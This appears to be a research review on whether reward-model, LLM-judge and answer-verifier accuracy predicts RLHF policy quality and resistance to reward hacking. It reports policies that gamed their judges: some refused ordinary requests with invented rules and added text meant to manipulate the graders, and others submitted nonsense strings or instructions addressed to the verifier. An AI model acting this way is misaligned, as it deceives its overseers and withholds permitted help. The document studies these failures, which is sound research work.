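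The tasks may also contribute to the levelling off. Ivison and colleagues trained policies with DPO on 14 preference datasets and found that scores for factual knowledge hardly changed with any of them. If preference training can't improve some of the skills in an average, a better reward model can't improve them either. A test focused on qualities a reward model does influence might show larger differences among the nine. Reporting only the best checkpoints may also narrow the differences.

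### What six reward models can show

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Both responses in each pair are good by general standards, but only one meets that user's needs. To check whether accuracy on these pairs predicts training results, the paper uses PPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. A larger Qwen model then judges how well each policy's answers meet the users' criteria.

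The reported Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO results is 0.37, and the correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.26. For two older personalized benchmarks, the correlations with PPO results were only 0.03 and 0.14. The benchmark covers many reward models, but these correlations are based on only six.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
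| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| *Starting policy* | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The ranks in this table reproduce both correlations. Of the 720 possible orders of six items, about a quarter would give a correlation of 0.37 or higher, and about a third would give 0.26 or higher. With six items, a correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

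How well accuracy predicts PPO results in this experiment also depends on a single reward model, InternLM2-1.8B. It was by far the least accurate, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the policy trained with it was the second best. Excluding it raises the PPO correlation from 0.37 to 0.90.

The researchers defend the rankings by giving confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, which are narrow because each model judged hundreds of pairs per topic. These intervals show how precisely the researchers measured the six models' accuracy, but only testing more reward models could show whether another six would give a similar correlation. The comparison with the two older benchmarks has the same weakness because it uses the same six reward models and policies.

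The experiment's sample is small, so it provides better evidence against a general rule than for one. It shows that a reward model with poor benchmark accuracy can produce a comparatively good policy, and that a larger reward model can produce a worse policy than a smaller one from the same family. InternLM2-20B produced a worse policy than InternLM2-7B both here and in Frick and colleagues' experiment, which used a different training method and a different measure of quality.

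### Is accuracy necessary?

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. Their results support the second claim well, since the Llama-based reward models had the highest scores and still produced poor policies. Razin and colleagues proved the same point for reward models with perfect accuracy but low reward variance.

The first half rests mainly on three reward models whose labels the researchers had deliberately reversed. These show that a reward model with badly wrong preferences trains a bad policy, which few people would dispute, but not what score a developer should require. The reward model that scored 41.4 still improved the policy by 2.3 points, and the one that scored 49.8 did as well as those near 68. In this setup, the useful threshold was therefore between 41 and 50, well below the scores of leading reward models.

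Other evidence suggests that even a low accuracy threshold isn't universal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that inducing a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. A policy trained with InternLM2-1.8B as the reward model more than doubled its score, even though InternLM2-1.8B had a benchmark accuracy of 54%. The policy was very weak at the start, so even a crude reward may have been enough to improve it. The benchmark's responses also came from Gemini 3 Flash, a far more capable model, and InternLM2-1.8B may have scored the small policy's simpler answers more accurately than the benchmark's responses.

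The claim is easier to defend if it refers to accuracy on the responses that the policy writes. A reward model that usually preferred the worse of two such responses would push most policies in the wrong direction. A general benchmark measures that accuracy only indirectly. Developers have reason to test a low-scoring reward model carefully before using it and to include a high-scoring one among the candidates for a trial run.

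### Policy quality and reward hacking

All of these correlations are with policy quality, and none measures reward hacking directly. A policy with a low score may have learned too little, or it may have learned to exploit the reward model.

Frick and colleagues' experiment was especially unlikely to reveal reward hacking because it used DPO. The reward model scored only responses from the starting policy, so the policy couldn't discover an exploit during training and then produce more of it. It could still learn a bias already visible among the 16 responses. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may be more prone to overoptimization and may need different qualities in a reward model. They suggest that PPE's best-of-n measures, which predicted little in their experiment, might be more useful with PPO.

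Human voters can also reward some of the biases that a policy exploits. PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours longer responses. It agreed with 59.8% of the human votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues used for training. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter response, it was right only 6% of the time. The baseline therefore scores like an ordinary reward model on PPE's most predictive measure, although training a policy to maximize length is unlikely to make it more helpful. Training against Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, one of the three reward models that the baseline beat, produced the fourth-best policy.

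Frick and colleagues also recalculated the Arena scores to remove the influence of style. The best policy's lead over the starting policy shrank from 38 points to 32, so style explains a small part of its advantage. The correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on checkable answers didn't change.

Ivison and colleagues came closer to measuring robustness. When they ran PPO training for longer, scores on AlpacaEval kept improving, but scores on GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, got worse. Whether this counts as overoptimization depends on which benchmark one treats as the gold reward. They also found that the 70B UltraFeedback reward model worked well with a weaker KL penalty than the 13B version did. This suggests that the 70B model was more robust, although the two policies' average scores were close, at 62.8 and 62.2.

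The strongest hint of exploitation comes from the *Personalized RewardBench* experiment, which used no KL penalty. All six reward models improved on the starting policy with best-of-16, but two made it worse with PPO. With InternLM2-20B, one of those two, PPO lowered the policy's score from 0.123 to 0.007 on art and entertainment and from 0.138 to 0.009 on society and culture, but raised it from 0.148 to 0.214 on lifestyle. Overoptimization could explain these scores, but so could unstable training. If the proxy reward kept rising as the answers got worse, the policy had probably found an exploit, and if it fell as well, the training had probably broken down.

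## Generative judges with similar accuracy and different training outcomes

Several recent experiments with generative judges track both the proxy reward during training and the policy's quality, which helps distinguish exploitation of the judge from training that broke down. In these experiments, judges with almost the same accuracy have produced very different policies. But another language model usually measures the policy's quality, and some policies have learned to get undeservedly high scores from that model too.

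### Two judges, one policy

The clearest example comes from *R-Align*, which compares Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, with RRM-32B, a model built to judge responses. One of the paper's three benchmarks, HelpSteer3, consists of human preferences with written reasons.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
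| PPE human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The RewardBench 2 figures are high partly because R-Align splits each item into three pairs, which raises the expected score for random guessing from 25% to 50%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with an answer that a third model had written in advance. The policy received +1 if its response won and −1 if it lost. It also received −1 if its response was more than 40% to 60% longer than the prepared answer, so it couldn't win by padding alone.

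The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of science, coding, instruction following and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B. The rising reward makes a breakdown of training unlikely, so the policy trained with RRM-32B had probably learned to produce something that this judge overrates. R-Align doesn't identify what that was, and the two judges differ in both size and training. The comparison therefore shows that accuracy didn't reflect an important difference between the judges, but it doesn't show what the difference was.

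### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

R-Align proposes that training outcomes differ because a judge can pick the better response for a bad reason. In its example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and the judge compares a sympathetic, practical response with a clinical one. The judge correctly prefers the first, but only because it uses a bulleted list. The judge would get full credit on a benchmark, but a policy trained against this judge could earn reward by adding bullet points to any response.

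To measure this, R-Align gives each test item a reference rationale that names the decisive reasons for the correct verdict. A grader then accepts or rejects the judge's own rationale, depending on whether it names those reasons. This gives two measures:

Spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a rejected rationale / all correct verdicts

Fidelity score = correct verdicts with an accepted rationale / all test items

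The fidelity score therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). On HelpSteer3, the grader rejected 59.0% of the rationales behind RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of those behind Qwen3-14B's. RRM-32B's fidelity score is 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6%, and Qwen3-14B's is 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5%. RRM-32B therefore scores about 14 points lower on fidelity despite being 0.6 points more accurate.

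Training a judge only to reach correct verdicts can widen this gap between accuracy and fidelity. When R-Align trained Qwen3-14B this way, the model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align also trained another copy that earned reward only if the verdict was correct and a grader accepted the rationale. That copy reached 76.3% accuracy with 29.2% spurious correctness.

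### How much depends on RRM-32B

R-Align reports that fidelity predicts policy quality almost perfectly and accuracy predicts it poorly. The correlations cover seven judges: the two above, Qwen3-8B, and four that the researchers trained from the Qwen3 models. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without RRM-32B gives a different result.

| Correlation with the policy's average score | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes |
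|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, as reported | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity, as reported | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still has the higher correlation on all three benchmarks, but most of the gap comes from one judge. With six judges, the 95% confidence interval on HelpSteer3 is 0.00 to 0.98 for accuracy and 0.31 to 0.99 for fidelity, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The correlations also depend heavily on the best of the six judges, and without it they fall to 0.39–0.54 for accuracy and 0.39–0.77 for fidelity.

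R-Align doesn't list the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B, but we can estimate it from the six correlations the paper reports. A score of about 54.8 reproduces five of them, but gives 0.89 instead of 0.92 for the sixth, which is for fidelity on RewardBench 2. If this estimate is right, the policy still scored above the untrained policy's 53.9, so either the collapse mainly undid earlier gains, or the correlations use a checkpoint from before the policy reached its lowest point.

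Comparisons between judges with the same base model avoid some of these problems. The two judges trained from Qwen3-8B differ by at most 0.6 points in accuracy on any of the benchmarks. The one trained on rationales has a fidelity score 4 to 8 points higher, and the policy trained against it averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the other. This is the best evidence in the paper that sound reasons matter beyond accuracy, although it comes from a single pair. But training Qwen3-14B only on verdicts lowered its fidelity by 4 to 8 points, and the policy trained against it still scored slightly higher than the one trained against the original model, 59.4 compared with 59.1.

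### One model wrote and graded the reasons

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and also decided whether each judge's rationales matched them. For HelpSteer3, it wrote the references by combining human annotators' comments. For the other two benchmarks, it had only the correct label and was told to explain why the preferred response was better. A person might have preferred that response for a different reason, so a judge that gave the person's actual reason could fail to match the reference.

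Gemini 3 Pro also has the lowest spurious correctness of any judge tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the others, as would be expected if it recognizes its own way of explaining a choice. But strong models from other companies also do well, with GPT-5 at 11.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 12.5% on HelpSteer3, both in thinking mode. This suggests that the references aren't peculiar to one model.

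Human annotators repeated the grading for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, and Gemini 3 Pro's grades matched theirs well (F1 of 0.90). The annotators used the same reference rationales, so this check supports the grading but barely tests the references themselves. More fundamentally, a written rationale may not show what caused the verdict. A judge could give good reasons but base its verdict on formatting, and measuring fidelity wouldn't detect this.

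### Agreement with a gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared more judges, with tighter controls, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. As in other simulated experiments, they replaced human judgement with a strong model, in this case OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

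The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reasoning gpt-oss-120b produced when scoring, a step called distillation. They then trained with GRPO, using a reward that increased as their scores got closer to the gold score. The other reasoning judges skipped distillation.

Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They trained policies against the judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' responses to about 1,000 new prompts.

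| Judge | Agreement | Gold reward during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell while proxy reward rose |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Fell while proxy reward rose |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.99 | Fell while proxy reward rose |
| 8B, distilled from shorter reasoning | 85.99 | Better than with the shortest reasoning, worse than with full reasoning |
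| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.10 | Fell while proxy reward rose |
| 8B, distilled from the shortest reasoning | 79.88 | Overoptimization more severe than with the longer reasoning |

Three judges have agreement scores within 0.05 points of each other, but the gold reward changed differently during training with each. The judge with the highest agreement of all was a 14B model given a list of criteria for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b itself, yet its policies ended up with low gold rewards. A developer choosing by agreement would have preferred it to the distilled 4B judge, whose agreement was almost 4 points lower but whose policies kept gaining gold reward.

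Among the non-reasoning judges, larger ones delayed the decline and let the policy reach a higher peak, but every policy had declined badly by the end of training. A KL penalty didn't prevent this overoptimization at any of the four strengths that Liu and colleagues tried with the 14B judge.

A smaller experiment used judges that compare two responses. After fine-tuning, the 8B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Here the policy trained against the more accurate judge earned the higher gold reward. The policy trained against the non-reasoning judge exploited it, so 90% agreement with the gold judge wasn't enough to prevent overoptimization.

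### Policies that fooled the gold judge

With the distilled judges, the gold reward rose slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the outputs to find out why, and saw that the policies had learned to deceive the judges.

Liu and colleagues describe the Llama policy trained against the distilled 4B judge in most detail. Across the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added text intended to influence the judge. The gold judge gave these responses high scores, even though its instructions were to treat attempts to manipulate the score as very poor quality. They tried several stricter versions of the instructions, including some aimed at this pattern, and the gold judge still failed to detect it.

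On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the same policy's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against the reasoning judge that compares pairs, used different manipulative text and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

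Arena-Hard uses different prompts, a different judge and comparisons instead of scores, so these policies had learned more than the quirks of one set of instructions. However, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. The policies that started from the two Qwen models also did less well on Arena-Hard, so the deception didn't transfer equally for all policies.

At least two explanations could account for the distilled judges' result, and they could both be true. The distilled judges may have learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so that whatever fooled one also fooled the other. This fits the finding that policies trained against undistilled judges found exploits that the gold judge rejected. Alternatively, the distilled judges may have resisted the simple exploits, which left the policy to find one that works on language models in general.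 GPT-4.1's scores fit this second explanation better, since that model had no part in the training.

### What a judged gold reward can measure

If the gold reward comes from a judge that a policy can fool, comparing it with the proxy reward reveals only part of the error. Let p be the proxy reward, g the gold reward and q the response's true quality, all on the same scale. Then

p − q = (p − g) + (g − q)

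The experiment measures the first term on the right and assumes that the second is small. Suppose a useless refusal deserves a score of 1, and both judges give it 9. The measured gap between proxy and gold reward is 0, but both overestimate the true quality by 8 points. If the policy moves from ordinary responses that deserve and receive a 5 to these refusals, the gold reward rises by 4 and the true quality falls by 4.

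The policies trained against the distilled judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment exploited errors that the gold judge shared, so the rising gold reward doesn't show that these judges were more robust than the others. The non-reasoning judges failed in a way that the gold judge could detect, and a developer monitoring the gold reward could have stopped those runs when it peaked. With a distilled judge, the same developer would have chosen the latest and most deceptive checkpoint.

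If the gold reward falls while the proxy reward rises, that is still fairly strong evidence of a problem, unless the gold judge has started to penalize good responses. A rise in the gold reward is weaker evidence of improvement, especially late in training or after a sudden jump. The length of the run also matters. If Liu and colleagues had stopped after 600 steps, they would have seen slow, steady gains and might have concluded that distilled reasoning judges are safe to optimize against.

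Adding a second judge helps only if the policy can't fool both at once, and Arena-Hard shows that changing the judge, prompts and format may not be enough. Reading a sample of outputs revealed the problem here, but it might not reveal a subtler one, such as a false claim that sounds convincing. Tasks with checkable answers are a more reliable test, although they cover only part of what people want from a language model.

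Splitting R-Align's results this way gives a more cautious view of its policies. Five of its eight tests have answers that a program can check: two years of the AIME mathematics competition, the GPQA science questions, coding problems and IFBench's precise instructions. Language models grade the other three, which test conversation and open-ended requests.

| Judge used for training | Average on five checkable tests | Average on three judged tests |
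|---|---|---|
| *Starting policy, no training* | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and rationales | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and rationales | 57.0 | 69.5 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the judged tests. All six policies did worse than the starting policy on the checkable tests, some slightly and others clearly. Fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlates at 0.84 with the judged results and 0.32 with the checkable results, though both estimates are very uncertain with only six policies.

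R-Align attributes the losses to training on conversational preferences, which often reduces some ability in mathematics and coding, so these figures don't show that its policies deceived anyone. The losses were smaller with judges trained on rationales than with judges trained only on verdicts, by 1.7 points with the 8B model and 1.2 with the 14B model. But the reported link between fidelity and policy quality depends mostly on grades from other language models, which may reward some of the same features as the judges used in training.

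### A judge that improved along with its policy

Better judging and better policies do sometimes go together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges on 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. From these critiques, an auxiliary model learned to list one to five points that a good assessment of a given pair should make. A second auxiliary model checked each of the judge's assessments against the list. If the assessment makes m of the points correctly, leaves out u and gets e wrong, its score is

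q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An assessment that makes two points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong has a score q of 4/7, or 0.57. During training, a judge received a reward of 1 + 0.5q for a correct verdict, or 1.29 in this example, and no reward for a wrong verdict, however good its explanation.

Li and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on verdicts and with two earlier methods, RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF, which reward a judge for giving the same reasons as human critics. They trained all four judges from Gemma3-12B. Each judge then ranked eight responses to each prompt in a knockout tournament, and these rankings provided the rewards for 100 steps of GRPO with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

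| Judge | Average on seven judge benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting policy* | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Verdicts only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

The judge with the best benchmark average produced the best policy on all three tests. Language models grade AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but a program checks the answers on IFEval, so persuasive wording alone can't raise a policy's score there. Only the EnGRICH policy improved on its starting point on IFEval, passing 12 more of the test's 541 prompts. The gain is modest, and Li and colleagues don't report repeated policy runs that would show how much of it is noise.

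The other three judges are within 0.84 points of each other on the benchmark average, and their policies also perform similarly. The result therefore depends mainly on one judge that differs from the rest, as R-Align's correlations did. EnGRICH improved both the judge's accuracy and its critiques, so the policy results can't show which of the two helped. Li and colleagues tested judges without parts of the method on benchmarks and critique quality, but didn't train policies with them.

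The experiment measures the policy after only 100 steps, which may be too few for exploitation to develop, and it has no curve of proxy and gold reward. The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment needed at least 700 steps to find their most effective deception. The two experiments used different batch sizes and judges, so the step counts aren't directly comparable. EnGRICH provides evidence that a better judge can produce a better policy early in training, but it doesn't test whether the policy stays better under stronger optimization.

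### Judges compared with correct answers

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, whose known answers let researchers study a judge's failures without relying on a second judge. The judges saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and classified the final answer as right or wrong. They gave no written assessment, and the reward depended on how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No". The policies were small Qwen2.5 models, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty.

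Wang tested each judge on the policy's own answers before training. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is close to benchmark accuracy, except that the two answers may belong to different problems. To measure exploitation, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, and recorded the share of wrong answers above it. With FPR₀ for that share before training and FPR for the share later on, the fooled fraction is

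h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The measure is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as before and 1 if it accepts all of them. The table gives the results for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of new problems before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% |
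| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 9% |

More accurate judges were generally harder to exploit. Over all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). In the published figures, AUC is even more closely linked to the policy's final ability. Its rank correlation with problems solved at step 150 is 0.93 for the seven judges in the table, and the five judges used with the larger policy rank in the same order on both measures.

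These relationships are much stronger than most studies of public benchmarks have found, perhaps partly because Wang tested the judges on answers from the policy they would train, on the same kind of problem. The wide range of judges, from 1 to 8 billion parameters in the table, probably contributed too.

Accuracy still left much of the difference between judges unexplained. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same AUC, but the policy fooled Qwen2.5-3B on a much larger share of wrong answers. AUC also predicted the speed of exploitation less clearly than its extent. The correlation between AUC and the time until the fooled fraction reached 0.3 was 0.51, with an interval that includes zero.

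Even the most accurate judge in the table didn't measurably improve the policy. Later in training, that judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, up from 16%. Many of the wrong solutions the judges accepted were fluent and almost correct. In one, every step was right except the final sum. Averaged across runs, none of the 12 combinations raised the share of new problems solved by more than 4 percentage points at any point in training. When Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead, the larger one gained 5.4 points. The smaller one's gain of 2.2 points was within the noise, so its lack of progress under the judges may be due more to the policy and the short training run than to the judges.

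## Answer verifiers that score better and are exploited

A verifier that compares a final answer with a known correct one has a much narrower task than a judge of open-ended writing. A persuasive tone, for example, does not affect whether 45° equals π/4. The gold reward is therefore close to a check of the answer, and researchers can detect exploitation by running a more careful check alongside the one that supplies the reward.

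The check still misses cases where a policy reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected language models' responses to 2,500 science and engineering problems, and human annotators found that 17% had a correct answer but a flawed derivation.

### Correct answers that rules reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared verifiers on a fixed set of answers and then used the verifiers to train policies. They collected about 8,000 answers to mathematics problems and had GPT-4o label whether each matched the reference answer. Two people who labelled a sample of 1,000 answers agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

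A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Rule-based verifiers had a precision of at least 99%, but the simplest one, which mostly matches strings, had an average recall of only 86%. Two others that parse mathematical notation reached about 93%. In one example, the reference answer used the symbol for choosing 4 items from n, and the rules rejected the same quantity written out as a fraction.

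Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that these false rejections hinder training more as the policy gets stronger. To reduce them, they used a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks the answers that the rules reject. This can recover correct answers, but it also rewards the policy for any wrong answer that the language model accepts.

### Fine-tuning the verifier

One of the language models they used after the rules was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They had it judge many answers, kept the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of them. On the hard cases, average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and average recall from 0.49 to 0.62. A developer who compared the two versions on a benchmark would have chosen the tuned one.

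They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, with no KL penalty. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 55.0 with the rules alone and at 57.3 with the untuned verifier added to the rules. With the tuned verifier, it peaked at 55.6 and then collapsed.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared the training reward with an oracle reward, which they obtained by having GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. With the tuned verifier, the two rewards stayed close until about step 450, when the training reward jumped. The oracle reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as equivalent to the reference answer. With the other verifiers, the two rewards stayed close throughout training.

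A table of best checkpoints hides this collapse because it includes only the peak of 55.6, which makes the tuned verifier look slightly better than the rules alone. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best and the final checkpoint, with an oracle reward beside the training reward. The oracle can also make mistakes, and they cite tests in which GPT-4o wrongly accepted single symbols or stock opening phrases 14.6% of the time on average. In this experiment, the oracle rejected enough of the policy's meaningless answers to reveal the gap between the two rewards.

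The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two verifiers had different prompts. The untuned verifier's prompt contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsensical ones, such as a random string. The tuned verifier's prompt included the question but left out that instruction. Since the policy's exploits were nonsensical answers, the prompts may explain part of the difference.

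### Better recall and better policies

Huang, Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. In these runs, they compared the tuned verifier with General-Verifier, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers.

| Training data | Test | Before training | Rules alone | Rules and a verifier that the policy didn't exploit | Rules and the tuned 1.5B verifier |
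|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 (untuned 1.5B) | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 (General-Verifier) | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 (General-Verifier) | 35.9 |

Whenever the policy didn't exploit the verifier, better recall improved results by 1.9 to 3.6 points over the rules alone. The largest gain came outside mathematics, where answers take more varied forms and the rules marked only 35% to 58% of correct answers as correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most in training when answers are hard to check.

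The tuned verifier failed in all three settings. On WebInstruct-Verified, its reward diverged from the oracle reward after about 200 steps, and the gap reached about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. The resulting policy scored slightly below the untrained one on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. On Skywork-OR1, even the best checkpoint scored 3.2 points lower than with the rules alone.

### Testing verifiers with non-answers

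After seeing these exploits, Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested many verifiers directly. For 471 problems, they wrote 13 types of answer that did not attempt a solution, including meaningless text, bare claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the verifier. The table compares four verifiers on these non-answers and on ordinary answers. Precision and recall are averages over four mathematics datasets, where each verifier ran after the rules, as in training.

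| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Non-answers accepted | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B | 98% | 96% | 12.3% | No |
| Tuned 1.5B | 98% | 97% | 18.8% | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 99% | 99% | 7.7% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 99% | 98% | 0.4% | No |

The tuned verifier's advantage over the untuned one almost disappears here, because the rules already accept most of the answers that the untuned verifier would miss. Higher accuracy also doesn't have to bring greater vulnerability, since General-Verifier and xVerify-3B in the table were both more accurate than the tuned verifier and accepted fewer non-answers.

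The first three verifiers are generative, so they write an assessment as well as a verdict, while xVerify-3B is discriminative and outputs only the verdict. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can influence a written assessment, and that training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones may teach it to ignore superficial features. Model size was a less reliable protection than discriminative design. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of non-answers, but its mathematics-specialized counterpart accepted 12.0%, about the same share as the untuned 1.5B verifier.

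They also trained a policy with xVerify-3B running after the rule-based checks. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward at every listed checkpoint, and the policy's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550. The run with the tuned verifier had gone wrong well before that step. This was only one run, but it shows that a policy can train against a learned verifier for hundreds of steps without exploiting it.

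The non-answer test doesn't explain why the policy exploited the tuned verifier but not the untuned one. The untuned verifier accepted, on average, 22% of answers of the two types that the policy exploited, compared with 20% for the tuned verifier. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to discover the untuned verifier's flaws.

### A rerun with planted exploits

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) offer a more precise explanation in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They repeated the comparison with a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and three random seeds. They measured true correctness with a rule-based answer checker that did not affect the reward. The checker agreed with a human audit on 195 of 200 responses.

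Lyu and colleagues found only 19 non-answers among about 175,000 responses from the small policy, so they fine-tuned it on examples of 14 types of exploit before running 300 steps of GRPO. The table shows the results on problems that the policy seldom solved. Accuracy is measured on the policy's ordinary answers, half of them right and half wrong.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Runs in which the policy exploited it |
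|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (the untuned verifier) | 93.3% | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 96.7% | 3 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (the tuned verifier) | 97.9% | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B (discriminative) | 98.5% | 0 of 3 |

The order in this table matches the original result. The tuned verifier is more accurate than the untuned one but easier to exploit. The discriminative verifier is the most accurate, and the policy never exploited it.

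The tuned verifier accepted one meaningless string on 63% of problems, while the untuned verifier accepted it on 13%. For another string, the rates were 61% and 37%. Averages over a type of exploit can hide such differences, because a verifier's acceptance rate for one string may differ from its average for that type by up to 67 percentage points.

Lyu and colleagues combine a verifier's acceptance rate with the policy's habits in a measure they call exposure:

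exposure = responses per training step × share of responses containing the exploit × share of those that the verifier accepts

Their runs had 256 responses per step. If 2% contained the first string, the tuned verifier would reward it about 3.2 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.63), and the untuned verifier only 0.7 times. No exploit with a starting exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main experiment. In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the verifier, it started with the exploit with the highest exposure. The exploit with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of those runs.

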